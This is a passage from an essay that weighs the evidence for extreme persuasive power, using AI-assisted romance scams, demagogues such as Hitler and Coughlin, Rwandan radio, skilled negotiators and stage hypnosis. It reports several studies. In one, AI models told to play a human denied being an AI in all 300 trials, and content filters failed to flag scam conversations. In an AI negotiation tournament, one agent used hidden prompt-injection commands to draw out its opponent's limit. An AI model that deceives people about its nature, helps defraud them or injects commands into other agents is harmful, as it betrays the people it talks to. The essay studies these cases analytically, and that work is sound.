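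No insider described an AI that ran the weeks of conversation on its own. The main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less than access to the models. Insiders also said that companies left the stage of getting money from victims to their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The cost barrier has probably shrunk since those interviews, as Gressel and colleagues expected.

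The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI-related scams, which covers 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses, but victims can report AI only when they notice it. Someone who spent two months receiving love letters that AI had translated and polished would have little reason to suspect it.

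### A week with an AI and a human

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the operators' job unaided. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out, leaving 22 from 12 countries.

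The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The AI partner used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, inside a program that kept notes on earlier conversations and added delays and small errors to make the messages look like casual texting. Both partners had invented life stories and a similar plan for the week, which moved from light conversation to more personal subjects. All the chats were platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform.

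| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% (about 10 of 22) | 18% (about 4 of 22) |
| Share of volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

Volunteers also trusted the AI more on an overall score combining several standard questionnaires. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected. On two other scales, including one for how reliable the partner seemed, the AI's small lead could have been due to chance.

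The result for the app is less secure than the percentages make it look, because it depends on a difference of about six people. Each volunteer met both partners, so the right test compares those who obeyed only the human with those who obeyed only the AI. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which could easily be chance. Gressel and colleagues don't report how much the two groups overlapped. The human also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, so volunteers may simply have had a better reason to install the AI's app.

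The human partners may also have been a weak comparison. They lacked the months of practice that real operators have, and they chatted as part of their ordinary duties, with no gang boss to punish them for failure. The researchers accept that real scammers would probably have done better. The experiment therefore shows that an AI could beat briefly trained amateurs, but not how it would do against an experienced operator, let alone an insideman.

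Volunteers' comments suggest why the AI did well. One called it "a very good listener", and another found the conversations "almost addictive". The AI was nearly always available and never seemed bored. These advantages reflect patience and throughput (how much a persuader can produce in a given time) more than eloquence. The AI also made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but volunteers accepted its excuse that it was forgetful that day.

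Several volunteers suspected at some point that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them decided the partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but the volunteers may have noticed something odd all along and had no reason to act on it in a friendly chat. Some might have taken their doubts more seriously if their savings had been at stake.

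The study's seven days were also much shorter than most real scams, and its volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Installing a free app is also a far smaller step than sending money to a stranger. The 46% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people an AI could defraud, even among those who trust it.

The researchers found that safeguards did little to stop this use of AI. They told three companies' models to play a human, then asked them five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models denied it all 300 times. The researchers then ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three content filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, although one caught 98% of artificial tax scams. A tax scam contains threats and demands, while the first weeks of a romance-baiting scam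 look like two people getting on well. Companies have since replaced the models in these tests, but newer filters face the same difficulty if they judge one message at a time.

### What happened to the talent?

Talent still matters in fraud, but it has moved from the people who hold the conversations to the people who script them, whose work thousands of operators can use. Whoever first thought of praising a target's caution may have been as gifted as any of Maurer's con men. A team leader who sees that one reply works better than another can change the script for everyone. The senior staff who take over at the money stage still have to improvise, but only with targets whom others have already selected and won over.

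Nobody has compared scripted beginners with gifted con artists on similar targets, so we can't tell how much money the industry loses by using ordinary workers. But those workers do persuade people to hand over their life savings, which once seemed to require an exceptional person. This weakens the argument that such results are evidence of a rare power that a machine could amplify. If captives who never wanted the job can get these results by following a manual, we can't learn much from those results about the limits of persuasive skill.

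The same facts make AI fraud more worrying, because an AI that copies the procedure only has to chat as well as a tired worker with a script, at a lower price. By Herley's reasoning, lowering the cost of failure also makes it worth pursuing people who are less likely to pay. If a success is worth $60,000 and a failed courtship costs $200 in labour, a scammer should pursue anyone with more than about a 1 in 300 chance of paying. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the threshold falls to about 1 in 30,000, and many people whom scammers now drop in the first week would be worth months of attention.

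Even if AI handled the conversations, scammers would still need bank accounts, cryptocurrency exchanges and, in many places, officials who ignore the fraud. They would also compete with each other for the same lonely people, who might become harder to fool after repeated approaches. Lowering the cost of conversation helps most when any victim will do. A company that drops everyone who keeps raising doubts learns much more about finding people who will say yes than about changing the mind of someone it can't replace.

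## How much did demagogues' own oratory achieve?

Demagogues who won over whole countries might be better evidence of persuasive power than con artists, because a politician in a democracy has to win votes from whoever lives there, while a con artist can drop anyone who hesitates. Researchers can also test demagogues' influence more easily, because election results show how each place voted, including places that a speaker never visited or a broadcast hardly reached. Those places can serve as a control group, which most stories about great persuaders lack.

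### Hitler's speeches

Adolf Hitler is said to have boasted that he had "no equal in the art of swaying the masses", though historians have disputed whether he said it. The German authorities evidently feared his speeches. In 1925 Bavaria and many other regional governments banned him from speaking in public, and police reported that attendance at Nazi meetings then fell. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, including repeat visits. His party's vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

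Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tried to find out how much Hitler's speeches contributed to the Nazi Party's electoral rise. The party chose where to send him, so they couldn't simply compare the places he visited with those he didn't. They first estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, using factors such as the number of voters, the closeness of the last result, the distance to an airfield and appearances by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how their votes changed from one election to the next.

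Hitler's speeches made almost no difference in the four parliamentary elections from 1930 to 1933. Most estimated effects were less than one percentage point of eligible voters, and hardly any were distinguishable from chance. In July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, their vote grew slightly less in the places Hitler had visited than elsewhere. The largest effect was in 1930, when turnout was 2.4 points lower near his speeches, apparently because fewer Communists voted. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies frightened opponents into staying home.

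The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg, who had won 49.5% in the first round against Hitler's 30.1%, limited the campaign to six days and made no appearances. Hitler hired a plane and spoke at 21 events, up to five in a day. He lost by a wide margin, though the Hertie School's *Hitler's campaign appearances had little effect on election results* estimates that he gained one to two points in the areas around these events.

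### What the comparison could miss

Nobody recorded how individual listeners voted, so a speech's effect could be detected only in the results for a county. The average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If 10,000 of them heard Hitler and he won over 4% of his audience, the Nazi vote would rise by 400, or about one point. Half that effect could easily go unnoticed, although winning over 2% of a crowd in one evening would be respectable for an ordinary canvasser. The effect should have been easier to detect in small counties, but Selb and Munzert found no clear effect there either. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no visible difference.

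Some listeners travelled from neighbouring counties and took their enthusiasm home. Using those counties as controls would make the speeches look less effective than they were, so Selb and Munzert excluded any county within ten kilometres of a visited area from the comparison. They also tried wider and narrower boundaries for the 1930 election, using results from 3,864 municipalities, and found small effects close to the speeches that faded with distance.

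National publicity is a harder problem, because the comparison would have shown no effect even if Hitler's fame had raised the Nazi vote by ten points in every county, visited or not. Selb and Munzert think such publicity was limited, because the public media were mostly hostile and the party's own national newspaper sold few copies. That seems less convincing for 1932, when Hitler was running for president and almost all Germans must have heard of him. By then the study was measuring how much one more visit added when he was already very famous.

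The design also can't measure how much his speaking helped him inside the party. In 1921, when the Nazis were a small group in Munich, Hitler threatened to leave, and the other leaders gave him almost complete control because he was the speaker who drew the crowds. Selb and Munzert acknowledge that his later appearances may have raised money, attracted members or made the party look energetic. They found no sign that local branches grew faster after a visit, but their membership data were too limited to show short-term changes.

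### The radio priest

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from near Detroit, had a weekly radio audience of about 30 million Americans in the 1930s. In 1933 he told them the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". By 1936 he was accusing President Roosevelt of serving bankers and communists, and was backing a third candidate, William Lemke.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used differences in terrain to measure Coughlin's influence. Two counties equally far from a transmitter can get very different reception if a ridge stands between one of them and the transmitter. Wang therefore compared each county's actual signal with the signal it would have had on flat ground. The difference depends on terrain, which has little to do with politics. Signal strength didn't predict how counties had voted before 1936, and stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no similar effect.

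A one standard deviation increase in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 2.4 points. To turn this into a persuasion rate, Wang used a Gallup poll to estimate that the same increase raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 points. Dividing 2.4 by 12.1 implies that about 20% of these extra listeners turned against Roosevelt. Wang estimated that 71% of people would have voted for Roosevelt if Coughlin had been off the air, so Roosevelt lost about 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for him.

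The effect is large but uncertain. The standard error is about 8.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 46%. The poll recorded only which state people lived in, so the link between signal and listening is rough. It also asked about regular listening, so if Coughlin influenced people who tuned in occasionally or heard about his broadcasts from neighbours, the calculation overstates his success among regular listeners.

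In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang put Coughlin at the very high end of persuasiveness, compared with about 11% for Fox News and 6% to 20% for news media in general. But Wang's own list of earlier studies includes higher rates, such as 65% for an independent Russian television channel in 1999 and Martin and Yurukoglu's 58% for Fox News in 2000. Neither channel depended on one exceptional speaker. A high persuasion rate is therefore weak evidence of exceptional oratory, and we can't test how Coughlin's scripts would have done in 1936 if a less engaging priest had read them.

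Coughlin was also much better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning votes for his own candidate, William Lemke. Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon. Lemke's estimated gain was only about a tenth as large and could have been chance, except in heavily Catholic counties. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states.

Coughlin's influence went beyond one election. Places with better reception of his broadcasts bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War, and cities there were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund in 1940. Reception did not predict which cities had branches of an earlier pro-Nazi group in 1934, which makes it less likely that his stations simply served places that already sympathized with the Nazis.

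### When the government owns the microphone

German radio is a rare case of the same medium being used first against a demagogue and then for him. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled the political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, and by the election on 5 March the effect had reversed. He had gained a national audience and deprived his opponents of one, though he was no better a speaker, and listeners were no more gullible, than five weeks earlier.

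Even so, the Nazi broadcasts were not especially persuasive. Wang lists a persuasion rate of 8.9% for Nazi radio in the March 1933 election, compared with 36.8% for the pro-government broadcasts of 1930, which turned people against extremist parties. The two figures measure different outcomes, and the Nazis had only a few weeks to broadcast, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that Nazi propaganda had a unique power over its audience.

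Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio helped the party to enrol members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had a long history and backfired where it had historically been weak.

### Rwanda's hate radio

Some claims about broadcast persuasion concern the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station, encouraged the killing. Journalists and officials have called it "radio machete", and an international court convicted its founders of inciting genocide.

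In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills, much as Wang later did with America's. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village, and attributes about 10% of it, or some 51,000 people, to the station. By his estimates, the broadcasts account for nearly 30% of the people prosecuted for militia violence but only about 7% of the others. Most of the effect on militias came from villages whose neighbours had reception, which fits accounts of a few local leaders who heard the broadcasts and then recruited people in person.

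The broadcasts also made it clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property. Someone who joined in after hearing this may have changed his mind only about whether he could get away with it. The result was the same for the people who ran the station, but it depended on the government's power as well as on the presenters' words.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, that the popular view of the station was greatly exaggerated. He points out that the genocide was national, but the station probably didn't reach much of the countryside. The violence did not begin first where reception was likely to be best, and most of the killing was over before the most extreme surviving broadcasts. He also interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random from 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered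 the question said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their most important reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

Only four of the 34 broadcasts Straus could analyse definitely came from the month when most of the killing took place, and prisoners may not tell the truth about their motives. A man who joined because his neighbour told him to would also have answered "no" when asked whether radio led him to take part, even if the neighbour was acting on a broadcast. Straus concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and showing who was in charge. About 15% of his respondents said that radio led them to take part, which is not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. The two researchers' findings are much closer to each other than to the idea that radio turned a whole people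 into killers.

Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10% may still be wrong and is best treated as a rough guess. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Only about a fifth of the population had reception in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, yet a third of households owned a radio. People carried radios to work or listened with neighbours, and one militia member sat on his roof to hear the station and then passed on the news. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model didn't improve its predictions of where more people took part in the genocide. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally hide an effect rather than create one, but these errors may not have been random, since hillside villages could differ from valley villages in other ways.

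### Why the results differ

The effects in the table are not on a common scale, but the conditions differ in ways that could explain part of the pattern.

| Case | Estimated effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's speeches, parliamentary elections, 1930–1933 | Close to zero | Active rivals; radio mostly hostile until 1933 |
| Hitler's speeches, presidential runoff, 1932 | 1–2 points near the events | Six-day campaign; opponent made no appearances |
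| Coughlin's broadcasts, 1936 | 2.4 points off Roosevelt's vote per standard deviation of signal | Weekly programme over several years; popular opponent |
| Nazi radio, March 1933 | 8.9% persuasion rate | Government control of radio; violence against opponents |
| RTLM, 1994 | About 10% of participation | Government support; militias; civil war |

Hitler's speeches measurably helped him only when his opponent stayed silent, and radio began to help him only when he controlled it. In an ordinary campaign, rivals answer with speeches of their own, so a study of one side's speeches measures their effect after those replies have offset some of it. When the replies stop, that effect can grow a great deal even if the speaker is no more persuasive than before. Coughlin also depended on access to listeners. Broadcasters adopted a rule against selling airtime for controversial programmes, and he was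 off the air by 1940.

People who were already sympathetic responded most. Coughlin's persuasion rate was about 38% in heavily Catholic counties, compared with 28% overall, and Nazi radio worked best on people with old prejudices. This fits Hugo Mercier's view that mass persuasion mostly fails unless people already have reasons to agree. But Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) found evidence that people will also follow their leader to new policy positions. Many of Coughlin's listeners had heard him praise Roosevelt three years before he denounced him, so at least some of them seem to have changed their minds about Roosevelt along with Coughlin.

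Organisation and violence can produce effects that later observers credit to speeches. Selb and Munzert cite a study of 224 communities in Hesse, where Nazi support grew more in places with more party events. Hitler didn't appear in any of these communities during the period. The party may have held more events where it was already gaining, but ordinary local speakers were evidently enough for support to grow. In Rwanda, a broadcast's message could reach far more people once armed men carried it from house to house.

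Coughlin is the hardest case to explain by circumstances alone. He had no police, no militia and no monopoly on broadcasting, and he attacked one of the most popular presidents in American history. Besides talent, his main advantage was probably time. A Hitler rally lasted an evening, whereas Coughlin spoke to people in their homes every week for years, long enough for them to feel that they knew him. He also asked little of his listeners, who could vote for Landon without giving anything up.

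### Was the genius somewhere else?

Selb and Munzert conclude that mass unemployment, weak institutions and low support for democracy mattered more to Hitler's rise than his charisma. Unemployment can't be the whole explanation, because every German party faced the same depression. The German National People's Party, an older rival on the right, lost more than half its vote share between 1928 and July 1932. Circumstances made many voters willing to switch parties, but something about the Nazis attracted them.

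Those who credit Hitler with political genius reply that comparing votes across counties could not detect a talent for choosing the right moment, holding a quarrelsome party together or making rivals underestimate him. After his failed coup in 1923, he decided that the party should seek power through elections, even though many of his followers preferred fighting. In August 1932 he refused to become vice-chancellor and insisted on becoming chancellor. His party lost about two million votes in the November election, yet he was chancellor less than three months later. He owed the appointment to a few conservative politicians who persuaded Hindenburg that they could control him.

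This objection is fair and may well be true of Hitler, but it is very hard to test, because with only one such career to study, it is difficult to separate good timing from luck. The conservatives had their own reasons to make a deal, including a feud with the previous chancellor, and Hitler's refusal in August looked like a blunder until January. If they had made a different deal, historians might now cite that refusal as proof of his poor judgement.

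The reply also changes what the demagogues are evidence of. Deciding when to hold out for a better offer is strategy, and a person could be brilliant at it without being able to change anyone's mind. If strategy explains Hitler's success, his career is a reason to worry about a machine that plans better than any politician, but it is weak evidence about whether a machine could talk people into things that the best human speakers can't. The private bargaining with a handful of powerful people did involve persuasion, but its effect can't be measured with vote totals.

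## What do skilled negotiators do differently, and how much does it gain them?

Hitler's allies made their bargain in private, but researchers have observed other negotiators and can often measure the result in money. A good price doesn't measure persuasion, though, because a negotiator can win agreement by improving the offer, which is simply trade, as well as by changing how the other side sees it. *How well are you negotiating?*, a report from the sales training company Huthwaite International, distinguishes negotiation, in which both sides give something up, from persuasion, in which only the other side changes its position.

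### The bargaining range

Suppose Maya wants to sell Tom her used car. If they can't agree on a price, she will sell it to a dealer for £8,000, and he will buy an equally good car elsewhere for £10,000. These are their fallback options. Any price between £8,000 and £10,000 leaves both of them better off than their fallbacks, so that is their bargaining range.

Two equally good hagglers might settle at £9,000, and a brilliant seller might get £9,700. But if a second dealer offers Maya £9,500, she can get £9,750 from Tom just by splitting the difference, which takes no special skill. Anyone who saw only the final price would think she had become a better negotiator.

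When a deal covers several issues, negotiators can also gain by trading concessions on one for concessions on another. Huthwaite International gives the example of a hotel whose customer wants a lower room rate for a large group. Most of the guests will come by car, and the hotel's car park is half empty. Free parking costs the hotel almost nothing and is worth a lot to the customer, so the hotel can offer it instead of a discount and keep its room rate without relying on persuasion.

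The range depends on what people believe, so persuasion can shift it. If Maya convinces Tom that the other car has a failing gearbox, he may pay £11,000 for hers. A negotiator who could change such beliefs at will would hardly be limited by the range, so the question is how far real negotiators can do this.

### Watching negotiators at work

Rackham and Carlisle (1978), in *The Effective Negotiator*, studied what good negotiators do by observing real negotiations. Few researchers had managed this, because negotiators rarely want an audience. According to Huthwaite's *The Behaviour of Successful Negotiators*, the observers chose 49 skilled negotiators, mostly from unions, management and contract work. Each had to have a record of success, few deals that later failed, and a rating of effective from both sides. The observers counted what these negotiators said in 103 sessions and compared the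 results with those for a group of "average" negotiators.

| | Skilled | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Words that praise their own offer, such as "generous", per hour of speaking | 2–3 | 10–11 |
| Attacks and defensive replies, as a share of behaviour | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Planning comments about the long term | 8.5% | about 4% |
| Say they always review a negotiation afterwards | over two-thirds | just under half |

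The two groups said they spent about the same time planning, but the skilled negotiators considered more possible outcomes and gave over three times as much attention to points the sides might agree on. They set a range of acceptable results, while average negotiators tended to aim for a single figure. They also prepared each issue separately, so they could discuss the issues in any order.

Once the talks began, skilled negotiators asked more questions and checked about twice as often that everyone had understood what was being proposed. They talked more about their own feelings, sincerely or not. They gave fewer reasons for each point, since an opponent can ignore four good reasons and attack a weak fifth. They seldom answered a proposal immediately with one of their own. In 87 practice negotiations, people recognised a proposal as one 87% of the time, but only 61% if it came straight after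 their own. When they didn't recognise it, they mostly took it for disagreement or obstruction.

These habits are sensible, and most people could learn them, but the research doesn't show how much people gain from them. Rackham and Carlisle picked negotiators whom the other side already rated highly, so it is unsurprising that these negotiators irritated their opponents less. It is also easier to be calm and curious with a strong fallback, so a good position could explain both the manners and the results. The average group included people the observers had no information about, some of whom may have been excellent. Huthwaite also sells training in these skills, which gives it a financial interest in the findings.

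### The negotiator, the partner and luck

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, measured how much of a result belongs to the negotiator. It helps to think of any one result as a sum:

result = average + negotiator's usual advantage + partner's usual generosity + fit between the two + chance

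If everyone bargains with several partners, researchers can use each person's average results to estimate what the negotiator and the partner usually contribute. It is much harder to tell whether an unusually good result came from the fit between the two people or from chance. Repeating the negotiation doesn't help, because both people remember what happened the first time.

Elfenbein and colleagues got around this by recruiting twins. One group of twins bargained one-to-one with a series of partners, while their co-twins bargained elsewhere with the partners' co-twins in the same series. Suppose Ann usually gets £5 more than average, and Ben usually gives away £3 more. We would expect Ann to get £8 more than average from Ben, but she gets £14 more. If Ann's twin also gets about £6 more than expected from Ben's twin, the extra probably comes from how Ann and Ben fit together. If not, it was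 probably chance. The method needs many such pairs to show a clear pattern.

Like Maya and Tom, the participants were dividing a fixed amount. Fit explained more of the variation in their economic results than individual differences did. For their feelings about the negotiation, though, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as fit did.

So a negotiator who does very well against one person may do much less well against the next, which counts against the idea that someone could get almost anyone to agree. Ability still affects results, though researchers long believed that it hardly did. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein pooled the existing studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that intelligence, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all predicted how well people did. The twins also weren't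 elite negotiators, and individual differences might well explain more in a sample that included some.

The importance of fit also somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that an AI could gain by adapting its style to each person, although the twin study doesn't show how to predict which style suits whom.

### Talking someone down

Police forces began to train negotiators in the early 1970s, after terrorists took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, but hostage-taking is a small part of the job. Negotiators in the English counties of Norfolk and Suffolk attended 166 incidents in 2015 and 2016. Only 11 involved hostages or other victims, while 73 involved people who were suicidal or threatening to harm themselves.

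Negotiators learn a sequence called the stairway, which the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed. They start by listening, and show that they understand the person's situation and feelings (empathy). This lets them build a friendly connection (rapport). They try to influence the person only after that, and the last step is a change in behaviour. *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes a version for suicidal people that adds trust as a separate step before influence.

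All this takes time, and negotiators deliberately slow things down. *Hostage negotiator resilience* explains that this gives the person a chance to vent. Intense emotions also tend to fade over a few hours, and meanwhile the police can find out who they are dealing with. Negotiators who get tired can hand over to a colleague, which a hostage-taker usually can't do.

Hostage negotiators owe much of their success to the armed police outside. Richard Mullender, a hostage negotiator quoted by Huthwaite International, doesn't think his work was negotiation, because he could never give hostage-takers what they demanded. But the police change what hostage-takers can expect if they refuse to surrender. Officers surround the building, keep friends and onlookers away, and often control whom the person inside can talk to. A bank robber who could otherwise leave by the back door now faces a long siege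 that may end in an armed assault, so a safe surrender becomes the best option available. The negotiator still has to get a frightened person to see this and believe the promise of safety, which can take great skill.

A suicidal person on a bridge faces no such threat, so talking them back over the railing is much closer to pure persuasion. For a stranger to do this in an hour or two is an extreme result. But many people in this position are torn between living and dying, and the negotiator is strengthening a wish to live that is already there, so we can't infer that an equally skilled speaker could talk a contented person into dying.

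Nobody knows how often negotiators change the outcome of a hostage or barricade incident. *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents* (Neller et al., 2021) analyses 7,216 incidents from an FBI database and reports that a substantial majority of such crises end fairly quickly through negotiation, with nobody hurt. But police departments choose which incidents to submit, and the records probably contain many errors and gaps. The data also lack a control group. Some people would have come out anyway once they calmed down, and police could not ethically withhold negotiators at random to find out how many.

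A University of Twente simulation, described by CREST, came closer to a controlled test. Participants used video and a script to imagine themselves on the edge of a bridge, then exchanged text messages with a pre-programmed negotiator. When the negotiator built a relationship before asking them to move to safety, 55% agreed, compared with 32% when it asked at once. That is a respectable gain of 23 points, but imagining a crisis is very different from being in one. Building the relationship also took time, so some of the gain may have come from the delay. Still, nearly a third agreed without any relationship-building, and in a survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries, 78% had seen such shortcuts work in real incidents.

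### A tournament for AI negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested warmth and toughness on a scale impossible with human negotiators. They invited 253 participants from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each negotiator bargained with every other over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

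The researchers had another AI model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often. In negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points overall, but only because they failed less often. In completed deals, they earned fewer points than cold negotiators, and dominant negotiators earned more. For example, a warm negotiator that closed 80% of its deals for 50 points each would average 40 points per attempt, while a tough one that closed 60% for 60 points each would average 36.

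These are correlations, and the people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The competition's final ranking also included the other side's satisfaction, which favoured warmth.

The overall winner followed instructions to prepare at length before it spoke. It worked out its goals, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted, much as a negotiation textbook would advise. It did well on every measure, reaching agreement 81% of the time and ranking in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

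The AI negotiator that claimed the most value for itself did so partly by cheating. It hid commands in its messages (prompt injection) that made the opposing AI reveal what it was prepared to accept. Whenever the opponent then offered less than that, the negotiator asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question made popular by Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%. No human would fall for the hidden commands, so this negotiator's success is weak evidence of its power over people. But it shows how valuable it is to know the other side's limit, which a person might reveal to an AI in other ways.

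Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the AI negotiators in 1,550 negotiations, but they were still collecting data when they published their results. Human and AI ratings of the experience were moderately correlated (r = 0.54), so warmth may well please people too. The tournament doesn't show whether the best of these negotiators would beat a trained human, and far stronger models have since replaced the one it used.

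Companies already use AI negotiators to handle more contracts than their staff can. In 2022 Walmart brought in a system from a company called Pactum to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too numerous for its staff to deal with one by one. Walmart could benefit even if the AI did worse on each contract than a good human buyer, because otherwise nobody would have negotiated those contracts.

### Agreement without persuasion

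Negotiators are weak evidence for extreme persuasive power. The best seem to listen and prepare better than others, and they probably get a larger share of the bargaining range, but none of this research shows them regularly getting the other side to accept a deal worse than its fallback. This may be partly because we call people who do that con artists rather than negotiators.

An AI might not need to negotiate any better than skilled humans do to get its way. If it could offer people things they badly wanted, such as money, medical advice or a lead over a competitor, many would agree to its terms because the trade was good for them. The danger would lie in what it asked for in return, and people watching for manipulation might not notice any.

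## Do stage hypnotists and mentalists control minds?

A stage hypnotist seems able to make a stranger bark like a dog within minutes. Mentalists, magicians who specialise in apparent mind-reading and mind control, seem to put thoughts into people's heads. If these performances were what they appear to be, they would be evidence for level 4b on the scale of superpersuasion, where a persuader gets people to act out of character by means they can't understand.

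### How a hypnosis show picks its cast

Hypnosis usually begins with an induction, in which the hypnotist tells people to relax and concentrate. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, for example that an arm has become too stiff to bend. Stage hypnotists work in comedy clubs, on college campuses and at company events. *Beyond Svengali* (Stroud, 2013) describes how they invite volunteers on stage, lead them through an induction and then guide them through a series of performances.

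Most of the unsuitable people have dropped out by then. Those who dislike the idea of hypnosis stay at home, and shy people stay in their seats. Many hypnotists also test the whole audience, for example by asking people to clasp their hands and imagine that they can't pull them apart, and look for those whose hands seem stuck. During the induction they send back volunteers who respond poorly. An article in Nautilus quotes one such dismissal: "I can tell you're acting, mate, get off the stage."

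Psychologists use standard scales, such as the 12-item Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form A, to measure how strongly people respond to hypnosis. *No Association Between Hypnotizability and Basal Ganglia Morphometry*, a brain-imaging study, gives the usual split as about 15% of people with high scores (8 or more), 70% in the middle and 15% with low scores (4 or less). An audience of 500 would therefore include about 75 highly responsive people. Whalley's *How is hypnosis measured?* puts the highly responsive share at 10%, which would mean 50 people.

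The audience at a hypnosis show probably includes a larger share of highly responsive people than the general population does. *HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) compiles results from a related test, the Harvard scale, on which the highly responsive share ranged from 17% to 48% across 15 samples. On a shorter version, the share averaged 16% in four studies of people with no special interest in hypnosis, but was 56% among people at a hypnosis meeting.

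A hypnosis show needs only about ten volunteers who perform well. If 15% of the audience is highly responsive, the chance that ten people picked at random are all highly responsive is about six in a billion. Such a group would be much more likely if the hypnotist first screened people with quick tests, each of which passed 80% of the highly responsive people and 20% of everyone else.

| | Highly responsive | Others | Highly responsive share |
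|---|---|---|---|
| Whole audience | 75 | 425 | 15% |
| After one test | 60 | 85 | 41% |
| After two tests | 48 | 17 | 74% |
| After three tests | 38 | 3 | Over 90% |

The pass rates are invented, and real tests would work less well because someone who passes one by luck or acting may pass the next the same way. But a few minutes of crude testing could still fill a stage with people who respond far more strongly than the average spectator, so the audience would see the hypnotist succeed with nearly everyone on stage.

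### Pressure to play along

The psychologists William Meeker and Theodore Barber gave the best-known explanation of stage hypnosis in 1971. They argued that many people respond well to suggestions without any hypnosis, and that the hypnotist selects the most responsive of them. Once the hypnotist calls the procedure "hypnosis", volunteers know how they are expected to behave. A volunteer in front of a laughing crowd would also find it awkward to stop and say that nothing is happening.

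Much of a stage hypnosis show doesn't involve suggestion. A hypnotist who tells a volunteer to dance is giving an instruction, and people can dance when they're fully awake. Meeker and Barber also described tricks that hypnotists may use, such as quietly asking a volunteer to help entertain the audience, or suggesting that an arm won't bend and moving on before anyone tries to bend it. In the "human plank", a volunteer lies stiffly between two chairs, which looks impossible but which most healthy people can do without hypnosis.

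It is hard to tell how many volunteers in a given show are having unusual experiences and how many are playing along. The hypnotist has little reason to find out, because the show works either way.

### The snake and the acid

Making a fool of oneself at a party does little harm, but two earlier experimenters, Rowland and Young, had reported that hypnotised people would reach for a dangerous snake or throw acid at someone. When Rowland asked 42 people who weren't hypnotised to pick up a rattlesnake, all but one refused to go near the box.

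In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) repeated this work at the University of Sydney with better comparison groups. They asked six deeply hypnotised students to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the students from the snake. The experimenter washed the students' hands immediately after they touched the acid, and secretly replaced it with a harmless liquid before the last task. Five of the six students attempted all three tasks. The sixth had become too upset at the sight of a harmless lizard to continue.

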